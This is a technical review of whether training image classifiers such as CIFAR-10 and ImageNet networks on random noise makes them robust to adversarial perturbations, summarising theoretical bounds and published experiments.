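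Training on noise reduces a classifier's reliance on the pattern, and the gradient penalty determines by how much. For a linear classifier that can use only this pattern, with targets of +1 and −1, minimising the penalised error shrinks the output to a fraction r²/(1 + r²) of its full value, where r is the ratio above. On CIFAR-10, the classifier keeps 99.97% of its output with σ = 1/255 and 43% with σ = 0.25.

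Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, expect added noise to weaken fragile patterns like this more than others, which fits the second figure. But the noise has to be comparable to a√d. For a one-step pattern covering a whole 224 by 224 picture, that means a sigma of about 1.5, which is more than the whole range from black to white. Less noise would weaken a pattern covering fewer pixels. This calculation ignores that real photographs also vary along any such pattern for reasons unrelated to the class.

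### Do classifiers really use patterns people cannot see?

Ilyas and colleagues argue that they do, and that this is a large part of why adversarial examples exist. By a feature they mean any function f that turns a picture into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

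$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

The faint pattern above is useful, but it is not robust against anyone who can change each value by two steps. Ordinary training leads a classifier to use every useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

Their main experiment tests whether a network can learn anything from non-robust features alone. They gave each CIFAR-10 training picture a wrong label, using the same wrong label for every picture in a class. They then altered each picture with a perturbation that made an ordinary network give it that wrong label. The perturbation had an L2 norm of at most 0.5, about two brightness steps per value. To a person, the resulting training set looks entirely mislabelled. They trained a new network on the altered pictures with their wrong labels, then tested it on untouched pictures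 with their true labels.

The classifier got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible features in the training set were all paired with wrong labels, so it must have learned about the true classes from the perturbations. When the researchers picked the wrong labels at random, accuracy was 63.3%. This second result is weaker evidence, because a small perturbation can also slightly strengthen a visible feature, and random labels no longer cancel that out. On a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 64.4% in the first version and 87.9% with random labels.

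They also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network already hardened against attack. A network trained in the ordinary way on those pictures withstood perturbations of up to 0.5 on 21.9% of test pictures, compared with 0% for one trained the same way on the original pictures.

If this account is right, noise training has a problem that more samples would not fix. People see no difference between a picture and its noisy copy, but the faint features are still in the copy and still predict the label, so training on it does not train the classifier to stop using them.

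Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that other adversarial examples involve no such features. He searched for perturbations that fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. His perturbations (up to 8/255 per value) fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained one 0.8% of the time, while perturbations made in the standard way fooled the fresh network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment, a new network trained on images with standard perturbations got 23.7% of the true labels right. A network trained on images with his perturbations got only 2.5% right, so his perturbations contained no useful information about the real classes.

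Nakkiran also built a toy problem in which every picture is all black or all white, with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value on a scale from −1 to 1, and 10% of the pictures have the wrong label. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per value. But a network trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted nearly all the labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 chosen to fool it, a tenth of the maximum noise in its training pictures. The wrong labels were essential to this failure, because the network had to bend the border between its two classes sharply to fit them. Each picture also kept the same noise throughout training, and adding new noise each time would have made the wrong labels harder to memorise.

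Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), that such bugs exist. They say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that enough do for the problem to remain after every bug is removed. That seems the right reading of both sets of experiments.

Later work suggests that the mixture depends on the size of the perturbation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable share of the smallest successful perturbations are bugs of one network, while most larger ones change features that other networks also use. When the researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the bug-type examples, as they had done with pictures in training, the network returned to the correct label on 86% of them. Standard adversarial examples, however, kept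 their wrong label 95% of the time. The researchers did not use added noise, but it may well act similarly, undoing the bugs of one network and leaving the shared features alone.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful non-robust features are in general. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a network trained with labels on these features alone kept about 65% of its usual accuracy, while two methods that learn without labels kept less than 15%. They conclude that the features are shortcuts specific to learning from labels. This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but does little to help noise training, which also learns from labels.

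### Where the linear picture fails

A neural network's border is not flat, and Fawzi and colleagues extend their result to curved borders only if the curvature is small enough. For a single random direction, the border must bend no more sharply than a sphere whose radius is over 5d times the margin, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, that is more than 15,000 times the margin. They could not measure the curvature in full, but flat slices through three networks showed little bending except where the borders of several classes meet. The curvature in one network met the condition for an attacker who can search a thousandth of the d directions. This evidence supports the theorem more strongly for mildly adversarial noise than for purely random noise.

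Ford and colleagues tested their formula. For each test picture, they found the sigma at which 1% of noisy copies cause an error, then searched for the nearest error. For most pictures in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to the error they found was close to the linear prediction, including for networks trained on noise.

The formula's prediction can be far off for an individual picture. For a photograph of a panda, it predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, while a search aimed at the same wrong class, a breed of poodle, found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong class found one at 0.024. Part of this gap arises because the prediction counted only noisy copies that the network labelled as the poodle, leaving out other errors. But the geometry does not rule out a region of error close to a picture that is too thin for random noise to hit. Step 1 of Bishop's derivation can miss such a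 region too, because it uses only the slope and bending at the picture itself.

One related result holds for borders of any shape. By a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat border is the best case. The theorem concerns the noisy copies, however, and the clean picture lies about σ√d away from nearly all of them. It sets no limit on the clean picture's own margin. (Later methods get a certified radius, a distance within which the answer provably does not change, by adding noise when the classifier is in use as well.)

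Networks can also depart from the formula in the other direction. A CIFAR-10 network trained on worst-case perturbations had larger margins than the formula predicts from its errors under noise. An MNIST network trained in the same way had apparently learned to round each pixel towards black or white. This network was more robust than an ordinary one to small worst-case perturbations but less robust to random noise. Under Gaussian noise with a sigma of 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network.

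## How many noisy copies would it take to cover the possible perturbations?

If the training data included every variant of a picture that people accept as the same picture, an attacker would have nothing new to try. Suppose each value can change by up to 8 brightness steps. It can then take 17 levels (8 lower, 8 higher, or unchanged). A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so it has 17^3072 variants, or about 10^3,780. This figure ignores clipping, which leaves fewer levels for values close to black or white. If each value can change by only one step, it has three levels, and a 224 by 224 colour picture has 3^150,528 variants, or about 10^71,800.

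Real training runs use far fewer copies. In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) trained a network with 250 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. Fresh noise on every pass would give 250 copies of each picture, or 12.5 million in all. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to be provably robust, the CIFAR-10 classifier that best withstands attacks in experiments was trained on 300 million different generated pictures. Even a billion copies of one picture would be only one in 10^3,771 of its variants.

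A trainer doesn't need every variant, because a classifier usually gives neighbouring points the same label. It might be enough to have a cover, a finite set of points such that every point in the region lies within some distance δ of one of them. The size of the smallest cover is the region's covering number, and comparing volumes gives a lower limit on it. In d dimensions, a ball of radius δ has a fraction (δ/ε)^d of the volume of a ball of radius ε, so covering the larger ball takes at least (ε/δ)^d of the smaller ones. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this is at least 10^924 balls if δ is half of ε, and still about 10^140 if δ is 90% of ε.

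Random copies also cover the possible perturbations poorly, because two random directions in so many dimensions are almost exactly at right angles. If an attacker moves a picture a distance r in some direction, a noisy copy at the same distance r from the original will typically be about 1.41r from the attacker's picture, farther than the original, which is only r away. A trainer would need more than 10^190 random copies of a CIFAR-10 picture before expecting one to be closer to the attacker's picture than the original is.

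### Why the count settles nothing by itself

Classifiers can correctly label images that are far from every training image. The CIFAR-10 training set contains 50,000 of the 256^3072 (about 10^7,400) possible pictures, and a new photograph usually differs from all 50,000 by far more than an invisible perturbation would change it. Yet the networks that Siedel and colleagues trained label more than 96% of new photographs correctly. If classifiers failed wherever they had no training image nearby, the same arithmetic would rule out image classification altogether.

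Shalizi's objection that a training set is a scatter of points with big gaps between them therefore applies to every learning problem, including the ones that classifiers solve well. The outcome depends on how a classifier handles pictures that fall in the gaps. A program that memorised its training pictures and guessed on everything else would need all 10^3,780 variants. For a linear classifier, the only variant that matters is the one that moves every value 8 steps in the direction that most reduces the correct class's score, because a classifier that gets that one right gets all the others right too.

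An argument based on a count of perturbations is therefore incomplete without a claim about what the classifier does between its training points. The published theorems on coverage differ mainly in that claim.

### The tube around the data

Photographs occupy a very small part of the space of possible pictures. Most points in that space look like static, and there seem to be far fewer kinds of change that turn one photograph into another, such as the object turning or the light fading, than there are pixels. Researchers often model this by assuming that the pictures of each class lie on a surface with k dimensions, where k is much smaller than d.

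In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) built a theory of robustness on this model. Their attacker can move any point on the surface by up to ε, so a robust classifier must be right everywhere in a tube of all the points within ε of the surface. The tube has all d dimensions, even though the surface has only k, because the attacker can leave the surface in any direction.

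They describe training by the region where it guarantees a correct answer, which is a ball around each training picture. This is more generous than noise training could ever be, since it amounts to using infinitely many copies of each picture and learning all of them perfectly. They then ask how much of the tube the balls cover. If there are n training pictures and the balls have radius ε, the balls' total volume is at most n times the volume of one d-dimensional ball. The tube's volume is at least V, the k-dimensional size of the surface, times the volume of a ball with d − k dimensions. Dividing the first by the second gives, up to a constant factor,

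$$\frac{\text{volume of the balls}}{\text{volume of the tube}} \;\lesssim\; \Big(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\Big)^{k/2}\,\frac{\varepsilon^k}{V}\,n$$

This holds when ε is small enough that the tube does not overlap itself. For a fixed number of training pictures, the covered share shrinks towards zero as d grows.

Even when the balls cover the whole surface, they fill only a small share of the tube. Take a flat two-dimensional sheet in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional space, with training points on a grid just fine enough for the balls to cover the sheet. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula, the balls fill at most 0.1% of the tube. For a 20-dimensional sheet, they fill about one part in 10^20. This is because a point at height ε directly above a training picture is on the edge of that picture's ball. If the point is instead above a spot at distance s from the nearest training picture, it is $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+s^2}$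 from that picture, which puts it outside the ball. In many dimensions, almost all of the tube's volume is close to its outer edge, where the balls leave these gaps.

So more pictures can fill the tube, but more noisy copies of the same pictures cannot, however many there are. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that on CIFAR-10, doubling the training set raised the share of pictures with a proven correct answer under attack by about 5 percentage points. At that rate, each further gain of the same size requires doubling a larger set.

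### A classifier that needs no copies

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training pictures and gives a new picture the label of the closest one. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared it with their ball learner on two flat k-dimensional sheets, one for each class, 2 units apart. Suppose every point on both sheets is within δ of a training picture, and an attacker moves a point a distance ε off its sheet.

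1. The lifted point is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+\delta^2}$ from a training picture of its own class.
2. It is at least 2 − ε from every picture of the other class.
3. The nearest-neighbour classifier is right if the first distance is smaller than the second, which allows δ up to $2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$.
4. The ball learner, with balls of radius 1, is certain to be right only if the first distance is at most 1, which allows δ up to $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$.

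The number of pictures needed to cover a k-dimensional sheet is proportional to 1/δ^k. The ball learner therefore needs more pictures than the nearest-neighbour classifier by a factor of

$$\Big(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon}}\Big)^k \;\ge\; 2^{k/2}$$

With k = 20 this is at least 1,024, and at ε = 0.5 it is about 18,000.

The nearest-neighbour classifier classifies the whole tube correctly without any noisy copies, so covering the tube is not necessary for robustness. It succeeds because its rule extends each label straight outwards from the sheet. The ball learner does badly because Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume that it may give any answer outside its balls. They state this condition explicitly, writing that adversarial examples will remain "if the method behaves arbitrarily outside of the ε-balls".

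Neural networks behave less arbitrarily than that outside the balls. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained small networks on two-dimensional sheets of this kind, using adversarial training, which searches each ball for the point that the network gets most wrong. The 450 training points lay on a grid, and the test points were at the centres of the grid squares, 1 unit from the nearest training point, so any move straight off the sheet left every ball. With 500 more dimensions than the sheets, the balls filled less than 1% of the tube. Yet the networks' accuracy in the 2019 paper, averaged over a range of attack sizes, was 87%, compared with 94% with only 10 extra dimensions. These figures come from two standard attacks, and stronger ones might find more errors, but a classifier that answered arbitrarily outside its balls would have done much worse.

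The theory did correctly predict the direction of the results. Robustness fell as the number of extra dimensions rose, and networks trained on 6,498 points were still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier that used 450.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also replaced the ball with a search region made up of all points closer to a given training picture than to pictures of other classes. On the sheets with 500 extra dimensions, average accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, the network trained this way got 76.3% of digits right under attack, while a network trained with a limit of 0.3 got 2.6%. (As Tramèr and colleagues found, the original label is not always correct after changes of that size.) Poor coverage may therefore explain part of the problem on simple data, but on the photographs in CIFAR-10 the two methods tied when averaged over attack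 sizes.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers are not a practical answer either. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every MNIST digit into the same uniform grey square, to which a classifier can give only one label. In the 2018 paper, a nearest-neighbour classifier got 78% of digits right under perturbations within that limit, but those perturbations were built to fool a neural network. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it.

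### How many copies force a margin?

Instead of covering the whole tube, a trainer might only want to keep the border some distance from the training pictures. Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) worked out how many added points this takes in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* They start with linear classifiers and two classes that a flat border can separate. Many borders usually fit such data. The guaranteed margin is the smallest margin, measured on the original pictures, among all linear classifiers that label every original and added point correctly. Without added points it is zero, since a border can fit the data while touching a training picture.

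For a linear classifier with d inputs, guaranteeing any margin between the decision boundary and the training images takes at least d + 1 added points. That is 3,073 points for CIFAR-10 and 150,529 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The classifier has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d weights and the offset b, and each added point places one constraint on them. With fewer than d + 1 constraints, it is always possible to tilt or shift the boundary until it touches a training image.

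If the trainer already knows which border has the largest margin, d + 1 points are also enough. The trainer places d points on that border with one label, then places another point among them, also on the border, with the other label. Only that border fits all d + 1 points. This is not a useful training method, because placing the points requires knowing the border that training is supposed to find.

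Added points can be less efficient when they lie near the training pictures, as noisy copies do. Rajput and colleagues construct data sets in which every picture of one class needs its own copy. The pictures lie far apart along a parabola. If one of them has no copy, the line that touches the parabola at that picture still separates the classes, with a margin of zero.

### Random noise in place of chosen points

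These minimum counts assume that the trainer places the added points well. For random noise, Rajput and colleagues draw each perturbation evenly from all directions and give it a fixed length r. This is close to Gaussian noise with r = σ√d. If M is the total number of added points, for all pictures together, then with probability at least 1 − p,

$$\text{guaranteed margin} \;\le\; r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M + 2\ln(1/p)}{d}}$$

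The proof moves the best border towards the training pictures. The border still fits the data until it reaches a noisy copy, so the guaranteed margin can't exceed the furthest that any of the M draws moves a picture towards the border. That distance is much less than r.

With CIFAR-10 as a two-class problem and 1,000 copies of each picture, M is 50 million. Setting p to 0.01 makes the square root 0.12, so the guaranteed margin is at most about 12% of r. If r is written as σ√d, the dimension cancels and the limit is about 6.7σ. Using a million copies per picture raises it only to 7.6σ, because M appears inside a logarithm.

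| Sigma | Length r (CIFAR-10) | Most that 1,000 copies per picture can guarantee | Fewest added points that could guarantee a margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 1.67 | 3,073 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.67 | 3,073 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.067 | over 10^540 |
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 0.026 | over 10^3,500 |

In the last column, the d + 1 rule sets the minimum for the two heavier noises, and the random-noise limit sets it for the two faint ones. No amount of computing will ever produce as many copies as the faint noises require, so the invisible-noise version of the proposal can't guarantee a useful margin just by adding copies, even for a linear classifier. All these figures are upper limits on what noise can guarantee. The guaranteed margin also never exceeds the margin of the best border, however strong the noise.

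### Noise can be too strong as well

Stronger noise raises the limit, but noise that is too strong can leave data that no linear classifier fits. Rajput and colleagues show this with a data set of two pictures, one for each class. The best border between them has margin γ, which is half the distance between the pictures. If one picture has at least 16d noisy copies and r is more than about 15√d times γ (equivalently, σ is more than about 15γ), then almost certainly no linear classifier fits the augmented data. That picture's copies surround the other picture, so no flat border can separate them.

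Between the two extremes, a moderate number of copies is enough. Let each of n training pictures have N noisy copies. Rajput and colleagues prove that a flat border very probably still exists as long as

$$r \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{\beta \ln N}}\;\gamma$$

where β is a constant that sets how probable. If N is also at least a certain multiple of d (they don't give the multiple), every border that fits has a margin of at least

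$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/d)}{d}}\;r$$

If a flat border has all the noisy copies of a picture on one side, it can't pass through the smallest convex body that contains them. With enough random copies, that body contains a small ball around the original picture. The border has to stay outside the ball, so the picture has a guaranteed margin of at least the ball's radius.

With r near the top of its permitted range and d² copies of each picture, the guaranteed margin is a fixed fraction of the best one, whatever the dimension. The total is about n × d² added points. For CIFAR-10, d² is 9.4 million, which makes about 470 billion copies in all. With a sigma of one eighth of the best margin, the theorem then guarantees about one eighth of the best margin, with less than a 1% chance of failure. (One step in the printed proof loses a factor of 2 in an exponent, and noise this weak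 leaves room for it.)

That is many copies, but a large computing effort could approach that number. If the noise were only as long as the best margin, the same formula would require about 10^170 copies of each picture for the same guarantee. The length of the noise matters far more than the number of copies, and useful noise is much longer than the perturbations it protects against. For a best margin of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the sigma in this example is about 0.06, and people would notice noise of that size.

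Rajput and colleagues don't know whether n × d² is the true minimum. They point out that fewer copies are needed if the training pictures form tight clusters. Copying one picture per cluster is then enough, and the covering number of the training set replaces n. But the pictures in a cluster have to be within half the guaranteed margin of each other. In the example with a best margin of 0.5, this is an L2 distance of about 0.03, so only near-identical photographs would qualify.

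### Borders that bend

An unrestricted nonlinear classifier can fit any finite number of noisy copies and still misclassify points right beside a training picture. Rajput and colleagues therefore restrict the nonlinear classifiers they analyse. They call a classifier respectful up to a radius R if, whenever a group of training points with the same label fits inside a ball of radius R, the classifier gives that label to every point the group encloses. Linear classifiers that fit their training data are respectful for every R, and nearest-neighbour classifiers are respectful as long as R is less than half the distance between the classes.

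The results for linear classifiers mostly carry over, but forcing a margin now takes more added points, at least d + 1 in each class. When the added points must lie near training pictures, some data sets require d + 1 of them for every picture, which would be about 154 million for CIFAR-10. Adding d + 1 points per picture is always enough if the trainer places them well and the perturbations are no longer than R. If the perturbations are longer than R, no number of copies forces a margin for some data sets.

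For random noise of length r, with r no more than R, the lower limit on the margin is the same as for linear classifiers. Rajput and colleagues also show that this limit is the best possible, up to a constant factor, because for some data a respectful classifier exists whose margin is no larger. The guaranteed margin in this setting therefore scales with the square root of ln(N/d)/d, which grows slowly as copies are added.

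Whether trained neural networks are respectful is an empirical question. Rajput and colleagues cite experiments in which networks often kept the same label all along a straight line between two pictures of one class. This is encouraging, but an attacker looks for exceptions. Any adversarial example found in the space enclosed by a picture's own, correctly labelled noisy copies would show that the network is not respectful there.

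### Which of the fitting classifiers does training find?

Rajput and colleagues' limits all concern the worst classifier that fits the data, which training isn't designed to find. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a classifier's weights in small steps that reduce its loss. It tends towards particular solutions even when many fit equally well, a tendency known as implicit bias.

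For linear classifiers the bias is favourable. If gradient descent continues long after the classifier labels every training picture correctly, the border drifts towards the one with the largest margin, even without noisy copies. The drift is slow. After t steps, the remaining distance is proportional to 1/ln(t), so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

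Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved that a nonlinear network can be just as slow. Their network has two neurons and one input, and is trained on two points, at −1 and +1, so the best border is at 0. Once the network labels both points correctly, the border's position is a fraction whose numerator approaches a constant set by the starting weights and whose denominator grows like ln(t). The border therefore converges to 0, but for almost every starting point only at the rate 1/ln(t). Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, which is plausible, but they don't prove it.

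The bias also depends on the training method. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows that when a linear classifier trains on worst-case perturbations of limited L-infinity norm, gradient descent tends towards the decision boundary most robust to those perturbations. Earlier theory had shown this only for step sizes that shrink exponentially as the dimension grows.

In larger networks, the bias can reduce robustness. According to existing theory, training pushes many networks towards a maximum margin in the space of their weights, which roughly means fitting the data with the smallest possible weights. For a linear classifier, this also puts the border as far as possible from the nearest pictures. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that in networks with one hidden layer, maximizing the margin in weight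 space can leave pictures closer to the border than they need to be.

They consider training points whose values are each about 1 in size and which are nearly at right angles to each other. They construct a robust network by hand, in which each neuron responds to one training point and ignores the rest. Changing this network's answer takes a perturbation proportional to √d, the largest order of size possible. They then show that training leads to a less robust network. In the idealised case of infinitely small steps, if the trained network fits the data perfectly in the limit, a much smaller perturbation changes its answer on every training point. The size of this perturbation stays bounded as d increases, provided the number of training points grows in proportion to d. The perturbation is a scaled sum of the training points, with one class added and the other subtracted, so an attacker could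 compute it from the data without seeing the network.

The theorem applies directly only to small training sets. At CIFAR-10's dimension it covers at most about a thousand points, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Vardi and colleagues extend it to larger sets in which few points lie exactly at the margin. In their experiments, the same perturbation also changed the predicted label of almost every point in sets much larger than the dimension. But their points are very unlike photographs, which resemble one another far more than random directions do.

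*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for data in well-separated clusters. Training produces a network that fills the gaps between training points well enough to label new samples correctly, even if the network is large enough to have fitted the data in a way that doesn't generalize. The network is not robust to an attacker's perturbations, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist.

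Smorodinsky and colleagues cite a proof by Min and Vidal that, on clustered data, a network with one hidden layer does train to a robust solution if its neurons use a polynomial version of the standard response function. Whether training finds a robust solution therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data. Apart from the result on worst-case training, these theorems apply to training on clean data, and they don't establish whether noisy copies would move a network from the fragile solution to the robust one.

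## Did training on random noise stop attacks when it was tried?

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this directly in the same 2014 paper where they called random noise inefficient. They used MNIST digits and a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the network's gradients to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel, then changes every pixel by the same amount (0.25 here).

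They also trained two control networks on noise of the attack's size. For one, they randomly added or subtracted 0.25 at every pixel. For the other, they drew each pixel's change uniformly at random between −0.25 and 0.25.

| Training | Errors on attacked digits | Average confidence in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random noise, plus or minus 0.25 | 86.2% | 97.3% |
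| Random noise, −0.25 to 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Attacked digits | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The plus-or-minus noise is as close to the attack as random noise can get. Both change every pixel by 0.25, so they have the same L2 norm (7, for a digit of 784 pixels) and differ only in the pattern of signs. But there are about 10^236 such patterns, and a network trained on random ones still failed on 86.2% of attacked digits. Goodfellow and colleagues give only one figure for each kind of noise, so the 3-point difference from ordinary training may be due to chance. The 17.9% also needs a caveat, because they tested that network with the same one-step attack it had trained on.

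Their explanation is that random noise does not, on average, push an image in the harmful direction, so many noisy copies are no harder for the network to classify than the original, and some are easier. They describe training on attacked digits as searching the possible noisy copies for the few that are very hard to classify.

Two years later, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported the same outcome. Its experiments replaced the attacked images in training with images containing several types of random noise, including one that raised or lowered each pixel value at random by a fixed amount. The noise "didn't help with robustness against adversarial examples".

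### A moderate gain from heavy noise

In 2019, Ford and colleagues used heavier noise and found a benefit. They estimated how far each test picture was from its nearest error, a finer measure than counting successful attacks at one size. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with fresh Gaussian noise in every batch, drawing sigma at random between zero and an upper limit, often 0.4.

On CIFAR-10, both noise training and adversarial training increased this distance on average, and both raised the sigma at which the classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies. Noise training raised the sigma more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. Ford and colleagues conclude that training on Gaussian noise "moderately improves" adversarial robustness.

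They also measured how well a network learns the noise itself. Each column of the table describes a CIFAR-10 network trained and then tested at one noise strength.

| Sigma | 0.00625 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy training pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy on noisy test pictures | 96.0% | 94.8% | 90.4% | 77.5% | 62.2% |

At a sigma of 0.15, the network labelled nearly every noisy training picture correctly but got more than a fifth of the noisy test pictures wrong. The noise changed in every batch, so the network can't have memorised particular noisy copies. It had learned to classify the 50,000 training photographs despite noise, but this ability carried over only partly to new photographs. Training on more noisy copies of the same photographs would help little, since the network already labels those correctly. Some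 of the test errors may also come from noise hiding the object in such small pictures.

The 0.00625 column comes closest to the invisible noise in the proposal. The network scored 96.0% on noisy test pictures, about the same as an ordinary network scores on clean ones (95%), so noise this faint gave it almost nothing to learn from.

Even successful noise training leaves many rare errors. For a network trained and tested on noise with a sigma of 0.1, about 40% of test pictures had an error rate of at least one in a thousand under that noise. If the border between classes is flat, the nearest error to each of those pictures is at most 0.31 away in L2 norm. CIFAR-10 tests usually allow changes of up to 8/255 in L-infinity norm, which can be as large as 1.74 in L2 norm.

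Training with heavy noise only slightly reduces accuracy on large, clean photographs. An ImageNet network trained on noise with a sigma of 0.4 got 74.2% of clean test pictures right, compared with 75.9% for one trained without noise.

### Leaving the noise on

Other researchers added noise both during training and when the classifier was in use. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) describes a network that adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 at the input and 0.1 before its inner layers. The network's answer for the same picture varies slightly from pass to pass, and the classifier combines these answers. On CIFAR-10, combining 50 passes instead of using one raised accuracy under weak attacks by about 8 percentage points.

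Under stronger attacks, with an average distortion above 0.93, a majority vote over several noisy passes was less accurate than a single pass. The paper's suggested reason is that most noisy passes are then wrong, so the vote is nearly always wrong, while a single pass is sometimes right by luck.

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared many defences of this sort, including Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise and several kinds of image compression. They began with an attacker who doesn't know about the defence and looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the undefended network. These attacks reduced its accuracy to zero. Disturbing the attacked pictures before classifying them brought accuracy back to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. The recovery depended mainly on how much a defence disturbed the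 picture, with little difference between types of disturbance.

The smallest successful perturbation moves a picture just across the border between two classes, so adding random noise often moves it back. An attacker who expects noise can move the picture further past the border, and Dziedzic and Krishnan found that such an attacker doesn't need to know which defence is in use. Perturbations they built against Laplace noise reduced the accuracy of a classifier defended with Gaussian noise from 92.5% to 23.8%. With no limit on the number of steps, the attack could reduce accuracy to zero.

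Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that perturbation defences offer almost no robustness to adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, unless the network was trained with the same perturbations. Even then, training gave only partial protection. The 2017 design, which adds noise before every layer in both training and use, held up best and did better than noise at the input alone. When the attack averaged over the network's randomness, accuracy fell by about another 10%. They believe the randomness still hid useful information from their attack, so the remaining accuracy is probably an overestimate.

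Their result therefore supports a different system from the one originally proposed, which adds noise to the pictures only during training.

### Flips, rotations and blended pictures

Researchers have also credited other kinds of augmentation with improving robustness. Newer methods include MixUp, which blends two pictures and their labels; CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another; and CutOut, which blanks out a patch. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, noticed that earlier tests had nearly always combined these methods with the older flips, rotations and colour changes. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each method alone and in combination, varied the share of altered pictures from 10% to 100%, and averaged three runs for each setting.

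MixUp and CutMix alone made networks clearly easier to attack than no augmentation, and CutOut alone made them slightly easier to attack. The older methods improved robustness by a wide margin, and the newer ones helped only when combined with the older ones. The share of altered pictures also mattered, most of all when the newer methods were used alone. In that case, altering more pictures with MixUp or CutMix reduced robustness.

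Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues kept the attacks very small, with an L2 norm of 0.1 or an L-infinity norm of one brightness step, to see differences between networks. Even so, in their CIFAR-10 plots every network misclassifies roughly half or more of the attacked pictures. Flips and rotations did help, but against attacks far weaker than those in the usual test.

They used random noise to test the networks, not to train them. They drew random perturbations of the attack's size and counted how often the predicted label changed. On CIFAR-10, it changed in roughly 0.3% to 1% of draws. Attacks also succeeded more often against the networks whose labels changed more often. This agrees with Ford and colleagues, who argued that errors under noise and errors under attack are related.

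They also compared the altered pictures with two data sets that Ilyas and colleagues had built, one from robust features and one from non-robust features. Pictures made with MixUp and CutMix were closest to the non-robust set, and flipped, rotated and recoloured pictures were furthest from it.

### Noise, jitter and several resolutions at once

The boldest recent claim for a defence built largely on random alterations came from Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They took the idea from human eyes, which make small involuntary movements and so never rest on one fixed image. Their classifier works like this:

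1. It makes four copies of a CIFAR picture, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and scales them back up to the same size.
2. It adds random noise to each copy (the paper gives strengths of 0.1 and 0.2), shifts it by up to 3 pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour.
3. It stacks the copies and classifies them together, having trained on such stacks.
4. It reads a prediction off many of the network's internal layers and combines them by a rule, called CrossMax, that stops any one layer from dominating.

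The last step relies on their finding that when an attack makes a network's final layer classify a dog as a car, most of the earlier layers still represent it as a dog.

The classifier was tested with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Most of the figures come from only 128 test images.

| Version | CIFAR-10, correct under attack | CIFAR-100, correct under attack |
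|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies at several resolutions | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| The same, combining internal layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such classifiers combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Best adversarially trained network they compare with | 73.7% | 42.7% |

None of the paper's own networks in the table were trained on attacked pictures. If the figures held up, random alterations and a clever vote would match or beat adversarial training. Even the result in the top row, which uses no vote, would be a large success for augmentation, although it doesn't separate the effect of noise from the effects of low resolution and shifting.

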